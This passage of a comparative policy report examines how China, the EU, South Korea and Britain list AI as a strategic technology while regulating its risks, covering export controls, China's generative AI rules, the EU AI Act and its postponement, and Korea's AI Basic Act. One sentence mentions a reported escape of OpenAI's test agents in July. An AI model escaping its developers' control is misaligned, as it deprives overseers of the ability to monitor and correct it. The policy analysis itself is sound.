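Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model. Chan (2026), in *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the 2 trillion parameter threshold, though the ministries named none. This threshold is convenient for a control list because developers can count parameters exactly. Like a limit on training operations, though, it is a weak guide to danger. The alternative test of "world-leading" abilities is closer to what matters but harder to apply, because a company has to know what its competitors can do.

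The two hacking entries are tied more closely to the harm. The existing catalogue already requires a licence for technology that finds vulnerabilities or that compiles and injects malicious code. The draft would keep the licence requirement for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. That distinction seems sensible, because defenders also need to find flaws, while few legitimate customers need software that generates new viruses. The Wassenaar members didn't make this distinction when they wrote their entry on intrusion software in 2013.

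### What China would count as an export

In June, American officials treated every foreign customer of two hosted AI models as a possible export, on disputed legal authority. The Chinese commerce ministry has set out its own answer in advance. Its spokesperson's explanation is in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by the state news agency. The question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. For a large model in the restricted group, that works out roughly as follows:

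- A foreign bank wants to run the model on its own servers. This is an export, and the Chinese developer needs a licence.
- The developer runs the model on a cloud it owns abroad. This is also an export, but the developer can use a simplified procedure such as an automatic licence.
- A lawyer in Toronto uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is not an export of the model.

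The third answer is close to the position BIS held for years before the June letter. It also suits Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they could keep expanding abroad while Beijing sees more of what they transfer. The draft is milder than restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, an idea officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July.

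The draft treats open models similarly. It doesn't cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. A company that wants to publish restricted AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as close to exporting on declaration. Webster found that Beijing had not settled how to balance openness with control, and in this draft it leans towards openness. Officials would learn about a release before it happened, when testing could still prevent harm, but an automatic licence doesn't involve a test.

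The ministry gave safety as its main reason, saying that malicious-code tools could be used against infrastructure and government systems, that non-state groups might obtain them, and that AI must remain under human control. Chinese commentators added a commercial reason. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), wanted to stop foreigners from having China's best technology "cherry-picked". The safety argument fits the malicious-code entry well but the chip-design entries poorly. An export rule also can't do much to keep AI under human control, because a developer can comply by keeping an uncontrollable model in China.

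One of the biomedical entries has the same limit. The Chinese draft would prohibit exports of methods for genetically modifying pathogens and for strengthening them by growing them over many generations. It would keep a laboratory from passing these methods to a foreigner, but it wouldn't regulate the experiments. The United States refused in July to fund similar experiments.

The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But the draft already has some force. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, including sales, licences and unfinished deals.

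### China's rules at home

China has no general AI law, although its legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Regulators write a rule for each kind of service as it spreads, a method that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. The main rules are:

| In force | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File details with the regulator where a service can sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
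| 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Check users' identities and label the content |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Prevent illegal content and discrimination, use lawful training data |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden markers in the file |
| March 2026 | Ethics review | Put projects before an ethics committee, with outside experts for some high-risk work |
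| July 2026 | Chatbots that imitate people | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; guard against emotional dependence |

Recommendation algorithms are the clearest case of a technology governed by both a list and risk rules. A Chinese company needs a licence to transfer one abroad and owes duties to the people who use it in China. Adding the algorithms to the export list didn't prevent China from regulating their domestic use two years later.

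The labelling rule also addresses an easily recognised harm. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, who posted a video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. The car was AI-generated, and old friends rang to ask him for loans. If he had posted the video a month later, the rules would have required a label.

China's generative AI rule has most of the parts of a risk-specific rule. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the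 algorithm works, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. California's SB 53 has no comparable inspections.

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, started a national campaign to enforce these rules against services that had skipped their filings, failed to label content or spread false information. In June it opened a website for public complaints.

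But the duties apply only to services offered to the public. A company that develops a model and uses it only internally is exempt from the generative AI rule, so the rule would probably not cover an incident like the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July. The March ethics rule might apply more broadly, since it can require outside review of highly autonomous AI in safety-critical situations.

Much of the harm named in the generative AI rule is also political. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A rule can be strict about such content and do little about a model that helps somebody attack a hospital, so counting binding rules would overstate how much China does about the dangers that worry safety researchers. But in *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a shift this year towards more detailed rules based on risk.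 The companion chatbot rule supports that view, because it aims to protect users from manipulation.

The same text also promotes the industry, encouraging companies to develop their own algorithms and chips and calling for shared computing power and public training data. The science ministry, which helps write the export catalogue, was one of the seven bodies that issued the text. In China one set of officials handles both rivalry and risk, and neither concern has displaced the other.

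### The European Union's list and its AI Act

In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended that member states assess the risks in ten critical technology areas, starting with AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology. The Commission chose these four for their power to transform other industries, their military uses, and the risk that people would use them to violate human rights. With the last criterion, the Commission made harm to individuals part of its definition of a strategic technology, which the White House has not done.

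The recommendation is a non-binding list of priorities. It mostly covers economic security risks, such as technology leaking to rivals. It has contributed to later measures, including a January 2025 recommendation that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, chips and quantum technology.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from what a system does to people. As Fry describes it, the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers:

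- **Unacceptable risk:** banned, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, guessing employees' emotions at work
- **High risk:** allowed under strict conditions, for uses such as hiring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure
- **Limited risk:** lighter duties to be open with users
- **Minimal risk:** no duties

Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must identify the software's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so for as long as the product is in use. Before the sale, the software must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and the company must register it in an EU database. After the sale, the company and its customers must monitor the software and report serious incidents. If the company changes the software substantially, it must go through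 the assessment again.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $2 billion in revenue could owe about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

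The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system that chooses targets can be as risky as any on the Act's high-risk list, but the Act leaves its regulation to national governments.

### The delays in Europe

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of digital law changes called the digital omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. They left the duties for general-purpose models in place and agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

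The Commission had also proposed that companies no longer be required to make sure their staff understand AI, and that governments encourage this understanding instead. Separately, it announced in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Commission justified the postponement partly on competitiveness, presenting the package as a way to cut costs and help European companies compete. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That reason alone might have led a regulator with no interest in competition to agree to some delay.

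The EU's changes to its AI Act are the best evidence outside the United States that worry about economic rivals can weaken rules on risk. An applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027 will have less protection than legislators promised in 2024. The changes are weaker evidence about the list's effect, because the Commission had already named AI a critical technology before the Act passed. AI stayed on the list while opinion in Brussels changed between 2023 and 2025.

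### South Korea's single law for promotion and safety

In 2022 the South Korean government named 12 national strategic technologies, including AI. A law that took effect in 2023 gives them priority in research funding and faster budget reviews.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines support for industry with rules about risk. It supports data centres, training data and small companies. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of the very largest models must assess safety risks and respond to incidents.

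The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, saying it wanted to give companies time to adjust. As in Europe, AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

A large company could treat a $20,000 fine as a minor cost, though an order to correct a violation might worry it more. South Korea shows that one statute can both promote and regulate a technology, but the first year will provide little evidence of whether the regulation changes what companies do.

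### Britain's investment law and its missing statute

The United Kingdom lists AI as one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Any buyer, British or foreign, who wants to take more than 25 per cent of a company in one of these areas must first get the government's approval. Without it, the deal is legally void.

Britain's AI category covers only AI that identifies or tracks people, objects or events, and AI for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. A fund that wants 30 per cent of a company whose software follows people across security cameras must notify the government. A fund buying the same share of a company that makes a chatbot for writing essays probably doesn't have to, although ministers can still examine the deal. British officials listed a few uses to solve a problem that BIS failed to solve in 2018, when it tried to define AI for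 export control.

Ministers can block a sale or attach conditions to it, but only because of who will own or control the company. The law gives them no say over how a British owner tests the software.

Britain has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing laws on matters such as data protection, medicines and financial services, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no legal power to demand them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, reporting of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international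 principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

That might be a reasonable order, since the companies building the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese. It also means that British law requires companies to report the sale of an AI company but not a dangerous model. Of the four cases, this is the one that crowding out is most likely to explain, but the government's stated reason is diplomatic. The same government has also put money and staff into testing models, which suggests it is not indifferent to risk.

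### How far four cases can take the argument

Governments can both list AI as strategic and regulate its risks. In China, the EU and South Korea, the list came before the main risk rule, so it did not prevent legislation in any of the three. This counts against a strong version of the crowding-out argument, in which a government must choose between the two.

The rules might still have been stricter, earlier or better enforced if these governments had cared less about competing. The European delay is consistent with that, and so are the defence exemptions in Europe and South Korea. These exemptions keep some of the uses that governments value most outside the rules on risk, much as SB 53 leaves out lawful federal activity. But governments often exempt their armed forces from civilian laws, so the exemptions might exist even if nobody had called AI strategic.

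Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the governments differ in many other ways that might matter more than a list. The Chinese Communist Party can regulate a large company without fearing that it will lobby the legislature or win in court. Most of the companies with the costliest duties under the AI Act are American, so European legislators were imposing much of the cost on foreigners. South Korea passed its law during a political crisis, weeks after its president had declared martial law.

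The rules also target different harms, so a simple yes or no in the table is misleading. A researcher could learn more by choosing one harm, such as AI-assisted hacking, and asking who in each country must test for it, who sees the results and who can stop a release. EU rules cover these points fairly fully for general-purpose models. In China, the clearest new provision on AI that writes malicious code is in the draft export catalogue. It would protect people abroad from a Chinese tool but would not tell the tool's maker how to keep it safe within China.
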